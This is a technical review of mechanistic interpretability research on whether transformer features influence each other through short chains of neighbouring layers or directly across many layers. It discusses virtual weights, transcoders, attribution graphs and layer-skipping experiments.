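Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, use averages in this way, for one MLP neuron at a time. They write the input to neuron $i$ as a sum over earlier components:

$$z_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_s c_s\,(w_i \cdot u_s) + b_i.$$

Neuron $i$ has input weights $w_i$ and bias $b_i$, and $Z$ is the normalisation factor. A component $s$ is an earlier neuron, one dimension of an attention block's output, an embedding or a constant bias. It has activation $c_s$ and writes in the direction $u_s$. The product $w_i \cdot u_s$ is a virtual weight, defined here for neurons instead of features.

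They then rank the earlier neurons and attention dimensions by how much their terms vary from one token to another:

$$R_{s \to i} = (w_i \cdot u_s)^2\,\text{Var}(c_s / Z).$$

A component whose term never changes can't explain why the neuron fires on some tokens and not others, however large the term is. Knittel and Pfister keep the token embedding and the highest-ranked components at their actual values, set the rest to their averages, and check how well the result matches the neuron's true input.

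The experiments used four sizes of GPT-2, with 12 to 48 layers, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a 24-layer model from Alibaba. An input reconstructed from only 5% of the earlier components still distinguished the tokens on which a neuron was active from the others. In most layers it scored above 0.9 AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the middle layers, keeping a random 25% of the components gave scores of only about 0.7 to 0.86.

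Errors might build up if every neuron lost most of its inputs at once, so Knittel and Pfister also applied the restriction to all layers together. At moderate levels, the model's predictions hardly got worse. As they kept fewer components, choosing them separately for each neuron gradually lost its advantage over ordinary pruning, which keeps the same components for all neurons. The advantage disappeared when they kept between 10% and 5% of components in the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% in the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% in Qwen. The dependencies are sparse, but a whole model needs more than 5% of its components to work well.

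The components important to a neuron come disproportionately from the layers just before it. Knittel and Pfister map this layer by layer, with 15% of components kept, but give no overall figure for the share that comes from nearby layers. The pattern has clear exceptions. In the GPT-2 models, the lower layers mainly supply their near neighbours, while some layers in the upper half supply neurons across a wider range. In Qwen, neurons rely more on attention outputs than on earlier neurons, particularly in the early and middle layers. In three of the five models, almost nothing from the first attention layer is important to later neurons.

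The pattern Knittel and Pfister found is compatible with many direct long-range connections, because a disproportionate share can still be a minority. Suppose a neuron has 40 layers before it, all the same size, and the test keeps 36% of the components in the nearest five layers and 12% of those in the other 35, for an average of 15%. The nearest layers are then three times as well represented, yet 70% of the kept components come from the other 35.

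It also overlaps with the argument from fading. The ranking depends on the variance of a component's contribution, which scales with the square of its size. At 4.5% growth per layer, a component 20 layers back writes a vector about 2.4 times smaller than a similar component in the layer just before, and its variance is nearly six times smaller. So nearby layers in GPT-2 XL would rank higher even if neurons were equally well aligned with all earlier layers.

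Because every test keeps the embedding, a neuron in layer 40 can always read the current token directly, whether or not any layer in between has rewritten it. The tests therefore can't measure how much neurons rely on this long-range connection.

Csordás and colleagues looked for direct effects between whole layers in Llama 3.1 70B, using ten maths problems as prompts. They removed one layer's contribution from the input to each later layer and measured how much the later layer's output changed. They did not let the change spread through the layers in between. The pairs of layers with strong direct effects were not necessarily close together. When they looked only at effects on later tokens, a few pairs had strong effects, and these are probably parts of mechanisms that work across several layers and positions.

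They also skipped whole layers and let the effects carry through the later layers. Skipping a layer in the first half of the model strongly changed what later layers computed. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on the layers after it, even though second-half layers were about as important for the current prediction as first-half ones. The second-half layers seem to adjust the output largely independently of one another. If so, long chains are more likely in the first half, and many late features act on the output without going through other late features.

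### Models that learn which layers to read

In a standard transformer, every earlier layer's output enters the stream with the same weight, so it is hard to separate which outputs are useful to the model from which are still readable after fading. Some newer architectures let each layer learn how much to take from each earlier one. *Residual Stream Duality in Modern Transformer Architectures* (Zhang, 2026) traces the idea to ELC-BERT, which gives each layer a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs, and DenseFormer, which adds such an average after every block. Both show that learned weights can work better than plain addition.

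The Kimi Team's version, called Attention Residuals, applies attention to layers instead of tokens. As *Depth Memory* (2026) sets out the method, the input to layer $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\,v_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\big(q_l \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)}.$$

Here $v_0$ is the token embedding, $v_i$ is the output of layer $i$, and $q_l$ is a learned vector for layer $l$. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ add up to 1. They vary with the text because the layer outputs do. A layer near the end of the model could take most of its input from layer 3 if that helped the model predict the next token.

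*Attention Residuals*, an explainer by the company Maxim AI, reports that even with this freedom, each layer gives the most weight to the one immediately before it. The formula normalises the layer outputs before comparing them, so a larger output vector doesn't get a larger weight just because of its size. The heavier weight on the nearest layer is therefore better evidence than the similar pattern in GPT-2, where the growing norm could account for part of it.

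But the largest weight may be half of the total or less. Attention Residuals also has a version that uses fewer computing resources by grouping layers into blocks. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that a layer in this version reads each finished block as one combined summary, so its weights can't show which layer inside the block mattered. The Kimi Team also reports that Attention Residuals improves performance. If models do better when they can read selectively from earlier layers, a standard residual stream probably makes some useful reads too difficult, possibly including reads from distant layers.

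### What neighbouring layers compute together

A model could also have many short connections without building much on them, if each layer made its own small correction to the stream whatever its neighbours had done. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, tested this by measuring how far a layer's output depends on the presence of the layers just before it. Let $h$ be the residual stream entering layer $i$, and let $g_i(h)$ and $g_j(h)$ be what layers $i$ and $j$ would each write on receiving $h$. For neighbouring layers $i$ and $j$, the joint part is

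$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h).$$

If layer $j$ writes the same vector with or without layer $i$, this difference is zero. For a longer sequence of layers, Kim and Lim run every subset and subtract whatever the smaller subsets can account for. The remainder exists only when all the layers in the sequence are present.

They followed seven models from the Pythia, OLMo and Amber families through training, using sequences of two to six neighbouring layers. The joint part grew in every model and at every length. In Pythia-6.9B, the joint part for two layers rose from 0.30 to 0.54 times the size of the last layer's own output, and for six layers it rose from 0.02 to 1.40. The ratio can exceed 1 because the calculation adds and subtracts outputs from different runs of the model. In Amber-7B, the six-layer figure rose only from 0.03 to 0.37.

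Kim and Lim tested whether the joint part matters by subtracting it from the residual stream and letting the rest of the model run. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same size. Removing the joint part did more damage in all 35 combinations of model and length. For runs of three layers in Pythia-6.9B, it multiplied the model's perplexity, another measure of prediction error, by 809, while the random vector doubled it. The gap was much narrower in Amber-7B, where the factors were 1.8 and 1.05.

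These results are strong evidence that layers do more than make independent corrections. They are weaker evidence for chains. Suppose layers 1 and 2 each write a signal of size 1, neither depends on the other, and a feature in layer 3 has the activation

$$\text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1),$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two signals. The feature fires only if both signals are present, so Kim and Lim's method would find a joint part for all three layers. But nothing here passes from layer 1 through layer 2 to layer 3. The feature simply reads both signals directly.

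The method also covers only runs of neighbouring layers, so it can't compare short connections with long ones. Skipping layers gives the remaining layers inputs they would never normally receive, which is a problem for the layer horizon too. Still, the location of the strongest joint computation fits what Csordás and colleagues found in Llama. In Pythia-410M, joint computation becomes concentrated in a band of layers early in the network's interior, before the late layers that mostly refine the prediction.

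### Why some intermediate steps are unavoidable

Arithmetic provides a different kind of argument for chains, since some features can't get all they need directly from the input. Suppose a model reads two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and needs a feature that fires whenever they add up to 5. If no earlier feature has combined the two numbers, each contributes to the new feature separately. With attention patterns and normalisation fixed, the feature's input has the form

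$$f(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,$$

where $u$ and $v$ can be any functions at all and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4),$$

because both sides equal $u(1) + u(2) + v(3) + v(4) + 2c$.

Suppose the feature fires when its input is above zero. To detect a sum of 5, it has to fire on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. At least one term on the right must also be positive, so the feature also fires on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which sums to 5. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because if both terms on the left exceed it, at least one term on the right does too. Ameisen and colleagues call this the *parallelogram constraint*.

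One intermediate step is enough to get round it. A feature $P$ with activation $\text{ReLU}(a+b-4)$ fires when the sum of two whole numbers is 5 or more, and a feature $Q$ with activation $\text{ReLU}(a+b-5)$ fires when it is 6 or more. Both satisfy the constraint. A later feature with input $P - 2Q$ then receives 1 if the sum is 5 and zero or less for any other sum:

| $a+b$ | $P$ | $Q$ | $P - 2Q$ |
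|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

Ameisen and colleagues found a different intermediate step in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", some features respond to the individual numbers, including their last digits. These feed what Ameisen and colleagues call *lookup table features*, which respond to particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. The lookup table features feed features for sums that end in 5. A separate path estimates the size of the answer, and the two paths together produce 95.

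The same links appear outside this one prompt. Features that promote numbers ending in 5 have strong virtual weights from the lookup features for 6 and 9 and from those for 7 and 8, among others. A general "ends in 5" feature is possible because each lookup feature handles a specific case and the later feature collects these cases.

Ameisen and colleagues checked the chain by reversing the sign of features' activations in the original model. Reversing the features for a last digit of 6 suppressed the lookup features for 6 and 9, and with them the features for sums ending in 5, but left the path for the rough size mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as one would expect if it had kept the tens digit and added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But reversing the features for a last digit of 9 gave 91, and adding 6 to 6 would have given 92, so the match with 98 may be partly luck. Reversing the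 lookup features themselves spread the model's answers over a range of about 5.

The same constraint applies beyond arithmetic. Without an intermediate step, a name-matching feature that fires on "Ann" with "Ann" and on "Bob" with "Bob" would, by the same calculation, also fire on at least one mismatched pair. Any feature that depends on how two things relate, rather than on each separately, may need such a step, while features that recognise a single word or add up separate clues do not.

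The derivation holds only when attention patterns are fixed. In the full model, a head computes where to attend by comparing vectors from two positions, so it can detect a match or combine two numbers without an intermediate MLP feature. The constraint also requires an extra step but doesn't limit how many layers that step spans. The argument would be the same if the lookup features sat 20 layers after the digit features and 20 layers before the features for the sum. Some effects of a lookup feature can skip the next link in the chain. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lookup features for 6 and 9 promote answers ending in 5 directly as well as through the features for the sum.

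## The view that features often act directly across many layers

The second view starts from the fact that the residual stream is a sum. A feature in layer 40 can therefore read what a feature in layer 3 wrote, though the signal may be fainter, unless a block in between cancels it. If the signal needs no further processing, passing it through a chain of intermediate features would waste capacity.

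### Virtual weights and interference

For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, Ameisen and colleagues define the virtual weight as

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} \text{dec}_s^{\,\ell}\Big) \cdot \text{enc}_t.$$

For PLT features, the number of layers between source and target makes no difference to the size of the virtual weight. A virtual weight from layer 3 to layer 40 can be as large as one from layer 39 to layer 40.

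Large virtual weights also arise by accident. A stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 perpendicular directions, while a dictionary may contain millions of features, so most pairs of features overlap a little. Two random directions in it have a typical cosine of about 0.016, but out of 10 million random directions, about a thousand would have a cosine above 0.058 with any given feature. Ameisen and colleagues call these accidental connections *interference*. When they listed the largest virtual weights of a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the features listed had no clear connection with games.

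One remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow kind of text. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues kept the features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 prompts asking for the sum of two numbers below 100. Most of the remaining connections made sense.

The other remedy is to weight each connection by how often the two features fire together. Ameisen and colleagues call one version *target-weighted expected residual attribution*, or TWERA:

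$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st},$$

where $a_s$ and $a_t$ are the activations of the source and target, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. The fraction is the source's average activation when the target is active, with more weight on the places where the target is most active. With this correction, many more of the game feature's strongest connections were interpretable.

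The correction has side effects, though. Here are four invented sources for a target whose activation is always either 0 or 1:

| Source | Virtual weight | Activity when the target fires | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | Never active | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | Activation of 5, one time in ten | 0.15 |
| C | 0.01 | Activation of 20, every time | 0.20 |
| D | −0.5 | Never active, because it silences the target | 0 |

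TWERA correctly drops A, which is pure interference, but it ranks C first despite C's tiny virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues saw many extremely small virtual weights become strong connections in this way. If C also fires on most other text, it adds about the same amount to the target's input everywhere, so it doesn't account for why the target fires where it does. TWERA also drops D, which may be the most important source, and leaves out everything that attention heads carry.

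A large virtual weight between two distant layers shows that features in the earlier layer can directly influence features in the later one. To find out whether models rely on this direct influence, researchers have to observe the models as they run.

### Deep networks as collections of shallow paths

An older argument for long jumps comes from image recognition. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, studied image classifiers in which each block adds its output to its input, as transformer blocks do. Written out in full, three such blocks compute

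$$y_3 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big) + f_3\Big(y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big)\Big).$$

A signal can go through each block or around it. A network with $n$ blocks therefore has $2^n$ paths, of which $\binom{n}{k}$ go through exactly $k$ blocks. Most paths go through about half the blocks. In a network with 54 blocks, over 95% of paths go through 19 to 35 of them.

Veit and colleagues then deleted blocks from a trained 54-block network. Deleting one made no noticeable difference, except for a few blocks that change the resolution of the image. In VGG, an older type of network without connections that skip layers, deleting any single layer reduced performance to chance. Deleting ten blocks from the residual network leaves only about one path in a thousand, yet its error rate was still only around 20%. Swapping blocks also made the network worse gradually.

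Deletion mostly destroys long paths, which may be why it does so little harm. If $d$ of $n$ blocks are gone, the fraction of paths of length $k$ that survive is

$$\binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

With ten of 54 blocks gone, this is 34% for paths through five blocks and about 0.04% for paths through 27.

The short paths also seemed to matter most in training. Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient (the signal used to adjust the network's weights) reached the first layer along paths of each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks it passed through. Almost all of it came from paths through 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths. Paths this short have to skip about three to nine blocks at a time. As a check, they trained another network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks at each step, which kept the paths short. Its error rate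 was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The argument is weakest in treating paths as separate. Because $f_2$ is nonlinear, the term $f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$ doesn't split into one part from $y_0$ and another from $f_1$. The paths overlap inside each block, so counting them doesn't show how much each contributes to the output. *On residual network depth* (2025) describes later attempts to make the idea precise, including jet expansions, a method that decomposes a network's computation into a sum over its paths.

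The deletion result at least partly holds for transformers. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that only the first layer was crucial, and that deleting any other single layer barely increased perplexity. But deletion tests may make layers look more independent than they are, because later components of a language model often compensate for a missing one.

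Deleting several neighbouring layers gives weaker support for this view, because the late layers behave somewhat like members of an ensemble but the early layers don't. Kim and Lim removed runs of four layers from the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B, whose normal perplexity on their text was 19.3. Perplexity rose to 38.8 without layers 26 to 29, and to over 8,000 without layers 3 to 6.

### What the later layers depend on

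The layer-skipping experiments of Csordás and colleagues, in which the second-half layers of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on the layers after them, point to the same division. To measure the effect, they ran a prompt normally and recorded $c_l$, the vector that each layer $l$ adds to the stream. Then they ran it again with an earlier layer $s$ skipped, recorded the new vectors $\bar{c}_l$, and calculated the relative change

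$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar{c}_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}.$$

They took the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so even an occasional dependence would count. This makes it more striking that the effects in the second half were weak.

Another experiment skipped a layer only for the tokens up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after it. Skipping layers in the second half of the model had almost no effect on the computation at those later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. If late layers were producing intermediate results for general use, one would expect later tokens to use some of them.

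The layers that no longer affect later tokens seem to refine the prediction for the current token. Csordás and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output matrix to the residual stream partway through, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting predictions start to converge on the final ones at around the depth where layers stop affecting later tokens.

This is good evidence for one kind of direct influence across many layers. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers. If a feature in layer 45 affects the output without changing much in the layers after it, it has acted directly across 35 layers. Late layers that hardly depend on one another must also get most of their input from further back.

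But another result in the same work fits better with influence that passes through short steps. Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the residual stream of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from that of a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and layers at the same relative depth matched best. The larger model has 48 layers and the smaller one has 28, so the larger one seems to do similar work in smaller steps.

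In *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) repeated the main experiments on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Layers in the second half again had much less influence on later layers. Neither training a model to reason at length nor giving it harder problems made it use more of its layers.

Where refinement begins depends heavily on the measure. One of Hu and colleagues' measures is the layer at which the model switches from writing against the existing stream to reinforcing it. In all but one of 36 combinations of model and task, this layer was between 56% and 75% of the way through the model. Another measure is the layer at which the logit lens's top five tokens begin to overlap substantially with the final top five, which was between 86% and 97% of the way through. On the second measure, the stretch in which layers merely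 refine the output is quite short.

The pattern also appears in protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the layer-skipping test to these models. In the 15-billion-parameter version of ESM2, skipping many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. Several of the protein models also had a region of weak influence among their early layers.

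The independence of late layers comes partly from how people usually train transformers. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) trained models that started shallow and gained new layers in the middle during training. On a task that involves keeping track of variables, an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models had about the same prediction loss as the ordinary model but did better on maths word problems (16% and 19% correct, compared with 14%).

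Some writers have also argued that late layers do little because the residual stream looks so similar from one layer to the next. This is a poor argument, as Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026) show in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*. Suppose every layer writes something completely new, uncorrelated with all previous writes and equally large. The stream after layer 40 is then the sum of 40 writes, of which it shares 30 with the stream after layer 30. On the similarity measure that Gahtan and colleagues use, the two streams score 30/40, or 0.75. They summarise the similarities between all pairs of layers in a single number, the "effective depth", which for this imaginary model is

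$$\frac{2L}{L+1}$$

for $L$ layers, and so is always below 2. Fifteen of the 16 real models they tested scored 20% to 44% lower still, largely because the writes of different layers are correlated. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a model has idle layers. The layer-skipping experiments avoid this problem because they measure what changes when a layer is missing.

### Carried forward or recomputed

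If early writes persist, it should be possible to predict part of a late residual stream from an early one without modelling anything in between. Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, tested this on Gemma 2 2B, whose stream has 2,304 dimensions. They fitted a linear map

$$\hat{v}_{l+k} = T\,v_l + b$$

from the stream at layer $l$ to the stream at the same token $k$ layers later. They then checked the predictions feature by feature, using features from a sparse autoencoder, which is like a transcoder but reconstructs its own input instead of an MLP's output. If the linear map predicts a late feature well, they count the feature as carried forward. If it predicts the feature badly, they conclude that the layers in between computed it anew.

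For features at layer 10, the maps from one and four layers back predicted many features almost perfectly, with $R^2$ (the share of the variation that a prediction captures) above 0.95. Fewer features passed that threshold over longer distances. At layer 20, fewer features were predictable even from nearby layers. Szablewski and Masiak suggest that the early stream has spare capacity, while later layers have to remove old information to make room for new results.

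They also estimated how many dimensions of the stream take part in this linear transport. They paired up directions in the two streams so that each pair was as strongly correlated as possible, and computed

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i \rho_i^2\big)^2}{\sum_i \rho_i^4}$$

from the correlations $\rho_i$. The results for layer 10 were:

| Layers back | Effective dimensions | Share of the stream |
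|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,198 | 95% |
| 7 | 1,453 | 63% |
| 10 | 1,291 | 56% |

The formula measures how widely the correlations are spread, not how strong they are. If all 2,304 directions had a squared correlation of just 0.1, $d_{\text{eff}}$ would still be 2,304. So the last row of the table doesn't show that 56% of the stream survives ten layers intact.

In a more practical test, Szablewski and Masiak replaced the real stream with the predicted one at five of the 256 positions in each text. They compared the damage with that of setting the stream to zero at those positions. Predictions from up to four layers back did less than 1.2% as much damage, and predictions from ten layers back did 7.1% as much. A linear function of the layer 0 stream is therefore an adequate substitute for the layer 10 stream, at least at a few positions at a time.

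Even so, a good linear prediction doesn't prove that a signal travelled directly. If a feature in layer 5 doubles whatever arrives from layer 3, the linear map will include that doubling without showing that layer 5 was involved. The test can also miss direct influence. A vector from layer 3 may still be present at layer 13 but account for little of a late feature's variation because other layers have written along the same direction. And since each map uses only one token position, it leaves out signals that attention brings from elsewhere in the text.

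### Direct edges in attribution graphs

Attribution graphs do include those signals, and they contain many edges that go directly to the output. Ameisen and colleagues gave their 18-layer research model the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and it assigned "basketball" a probability of 65%. The graph has two main chains. One runs from the words "plays" and "sport" through features that promote the names of sports in general. The other runs from features for Michael Jordan and other celebrities through features for basketball.

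The Michael Jordan features also have direct edges to the "basketball" output. These edges run only through attention heads, like the shortcut from "Analytics" to "DAG". One of the features, in layer 1, recognises the token pair "Michael Jordan", so the model identifies the name near the start of its computation. Features for the phrase "sport of" also have direct edges to the output.

The chains also matter, however. Suppressing the intermediate features for discussions of basketball had a large effect on the answer, which wouldn't happen if the direct edges carried nearly all of the influence. Both routes operate on this prompt, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

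Average path lengths give a rough idea of how many layers an edge spans. Ameisen and colleagues report averages of 2.3 edges for graphs built from CLTs and 3.7 for graphs built from PLTs. In their 18-layer model, that means typical spans of about eight and five layers. The PLT figure is better evidence because cross-layer writes don't shorten the paths in those graphs. However, error nodes still shorten them, and in one PLT graph the paper uses as an example, only 37% of the influence on the output traces back to tokens. True spans are therefore probably below five layers on average, though some edges are much longer.

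### Layers that undo their neighbours' writes

The main objection to this view is that many writes to the residual stream don't persist. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that different layers add to the stream. In five of seven families of open models (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), each layer tends to add a vector that points partly opposite to the previous layer's, mostly in the first two-thirds of the model. The cosine between neighbouring layers' vectors averages about −0.2 and is as low as −0.4 for some pairs. For comparison, two random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would very rarely have a cosine below −0.05.

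The models learn this pattern during training. In OLMo 7B, it was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%. It is also a direct response to the previous layer. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's write up or down before passing it on, the next layer's opposition to it grew or shrank roughly in proportion. When they removed the write altogether, the next layer often wrote something in the same direction as the missing write instead.

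If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length with a cosine of −0.2, the second cancels a fifth of the first along the first one's direction. This could mean that every feature loses a fifth of its strength, or that some features are deleted while others are unchanged. The difference matters because a feature at 80% strength can still act directly on a distant layer, while a deleted one can't.

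Patrawala and colleagues' results suggest selective deletion. They calculated how the next layer responds to a small change along each direction in its input. If the response is $\lambda$ times the change, then $1 + \lambda$ times the change remains in the stream. For the directions that made up the largest part of the previous layer's write, the values of $\lambda$ clustered around −1 and 0.5, so the next layer erases some of these directions completely and makes others 50% larger. Where neighbouring layers didn't oppose each other, most values were near zero. But the analysis covers only the top 50 directions of each write, which account for little more than 15% of its variance.

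Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers "propose" several candidate features and the next layer removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, one layer might write features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next might use the surrounding text to remove the two that don't apply. They didn't test this explanation, but it fits their finding that corrections are more common at numbers and punctuation than at ordinary words, and become more frequent later in a text, where there is more context.

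Erasure also makes direct edges in attribution graphs harder to interpret. Suppose a feature in layer 5 writes a vector that adds 2 to the input of a feature in layer 20, and a feature in layer 6 responds by writing the opposite vector. A graph built from PLTs would contain a direct edge of +2 from layer 5 to layer 20 and a chain through layer 6 worth −2. The +2 is a real direct effect, defined as what the layer-20 feature would receive if layer 6 didn't respond. But because layer 6 always responds, switching off the layer-5 feature would change nothing at layer 20. A long direct edge that starts in the first two-thirds of a model is therefore weak evidence of influence unless one also counts the short chains that might cancel it.

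However, this opposition is almost entirely between adjacent layers. Layers further apart write vectors that are, on average, perpendicular or aligned. A feature that the next layer doesn't delete may therefore be fairly likely to persist, and distant layers could still read it. But these are averages over whole layers, so a later layer could delete a single feature without changing the cosine much.

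Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in GPT-2 or in Microsoft's Phi models. Much of the evidence for short steps, including the layer horizon experiment, comes from GPT-2, where an early write should be more likely to last than in most newer models.

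## The view that the answer depends on what counts as a feature

The arguments for the first two views assume a fixed set of features. But researchers train a *dictionary* of features to describe a transformer's activity, and they can do so in several ways. A concept that stays in the residual stream for ten layers might be ten features in one dictionary and a single feature in another. A graph built from the first dictionary would then show a chain of ten nodes, and a graph built from the second would show a single long edge, although the model did the same thing in both cases.

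### One computation in three dictionaries

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, give a hypothetical example in which features A and B are in the residual stream from layer 10 to layer 14. The MLPs in layers 12 and 13 combine them into a third feature, C, which also stays in the stream until layer 14.

With a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, A and B need five nodes each and C needs three. Most of the edges between these 13 nodes only show that a feature persists from one layer to the next. PLTs describe what each MLP writes, so A and B each need one node, in the layer that first wrote the feature, and C needs one in each of the two layers that build it. A CLT can use one node per feature, because a single C feature can write to the outputs of both MLPs.

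| Dictionary | Nodes | Shortest path from A in layer 10 to C in layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual-stream features at every layer | 13 | 4 edges |
| PLTs | 4 | 1 edge |
| CLT | 3 | 1 edge |

If some MLPs also strengthened A along the way, the PLT graph would gain a node for each of them. The other two graphs could stay the same size.

An early set of feature graphs used the residual stream at every layer. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained sparse autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of each layer of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Their edges connect only neighbours. An edge can run from the residual stream to a block in the same layer, from a block to the next layer's residual stream, or from one layer's residual stream to the next. For that last kind of edge, they subtract whatever travels through the blocks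 in between. The strength of the connection from a feature $u$ to a feature $d$ one layer later is

$$\nabla_u d - \sum_m \nabla_m d\;\nabla_u m,$$

where $\nabla_u d$ is the derivative of $d$ with respect to $u$, and $m$ runs over the intermediate nodes. What remains is the part that the residual connection carries by itself.

Edges in these graphs cannot skip a layer, even when the signal crosses that layer unchanged, so long chains are not evidence that influence travels in short steps. The design also makes the graphs depend heavily on their residual-stream nodes. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms for the residual stream, their circuits explained much less of the model's behaviour. Removing the error terms for the MLPs and attention had a smaller effect.

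PLTs let an edge skip any number of layers, but each MLP has a separate dictionary, so a concept that five MLPs write needs five nodes. CLTs remove this repetition. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues use, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ at layer $\ell$ and the estimated MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

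where $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream that the layer reads. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. The matrix $W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the vectors that features in layer $\ell'$ write to the MLP output of layer $\ell$. Dropping every term except $\ell' = \ell$ would turn the CLT into a set of PLTs. All the layers train together to match the real MLP outputs, with a penalty that keeps the features sparse.

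A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature that reads at layer 3 can supply part of the MLP output at layer 10, whereas the real MLP computes that output from the residual stream at layer 10. The CLT can reproduce the output from layer 3 only if the relevant information was already detectable there, but the layers in between may still have contributed to the model's own computation.

Some researchers in the joint review by Lindsey and colleagues tested a hybrid design that adds a linear map $S$ from the input of each PLT to its output. If a feature in layer 3 writes a vector $d$, the map in layer 5 adds $Sd$ to that layer's output. This design is ambiguous because we can count $Sd$ as either layer 5's response to the feature or a second decoder vector of the feature itself, with identical numerical results. The review calls the second reading an "effective CLT". In GPT-2, these hybrids reconstructed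 the MLP outputs better than ordinary PLTs but didn't get significantly better replacement scores, possibly because the linear maps also pass on errors from earlier layers.

### When several layers compute one feature

One argument for CLTs is that the boundary between two layers may sometimes be irrelevant to what the model computes. If $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the MLPs of two successive layers, and we ignore attention, the stream after both is

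$$x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big).$$

If the second MLP doesn't respond to what the first one wrote, the last term is just $f_2(x)$ and the total is $x + f_1(x) + f_2(x)$. A single MLP with the neurons of both could produce the same total. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues describe such layers as "almost parallel branches". They expect a model to spread a one-step computation over several layers when it has more layers than the computation has steps. This is *cross-layer superposition*, in which one feature depends on neurons in several layers, just as in ordinary superposition it depends on several neurons in one layer.

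PLTs would represent such a feature as several near-duplicates in successive layers, with little or no influence on one another. Merging them into one CLT feature loses nothing important, because the later MLPs could have done their computation at the first layer. In an *amplification chain*, each near-duplicate activates the next. Merging these also removes repetition but hides real steps in the model's computation. The two cases may look the same in a list of features, and only the edges between the duplicates distinguish them.

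Kim and Lim's results show that neighbouring layers as a whole are often far from parallel. Those results cover everything a layer writes, so individual features could still be in cross-layer superposition.

To look for shared structure, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained a *crosscoder*, a dictionary whose features can read from and write to several layers, on the residual stream of an 18-layer model. It performed substantially better than 18 separate sparse autoencoders with the same total number of features, which implies that much of the content repeats from layer to layer. Most crosscoder features were strongest at one layer and weaker before and after it, often fading so gradually that they covered much of the model. Cross-layer superposition would explain this pattern, but they point out that it would also appear if one layer produced a feature and the next amplified it.

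The direction of a typical feature also changed substantially from layer to layer, even where the feature stayed strong. A residual connection copies a vector without rotating it, so attention heads or MLPs must have added something to the vector between layers. In a related experiment on a single MLP, many features appeared in both its input and its output, but often in very different directions. The MLP seems to pass these features on without changing when they fire.

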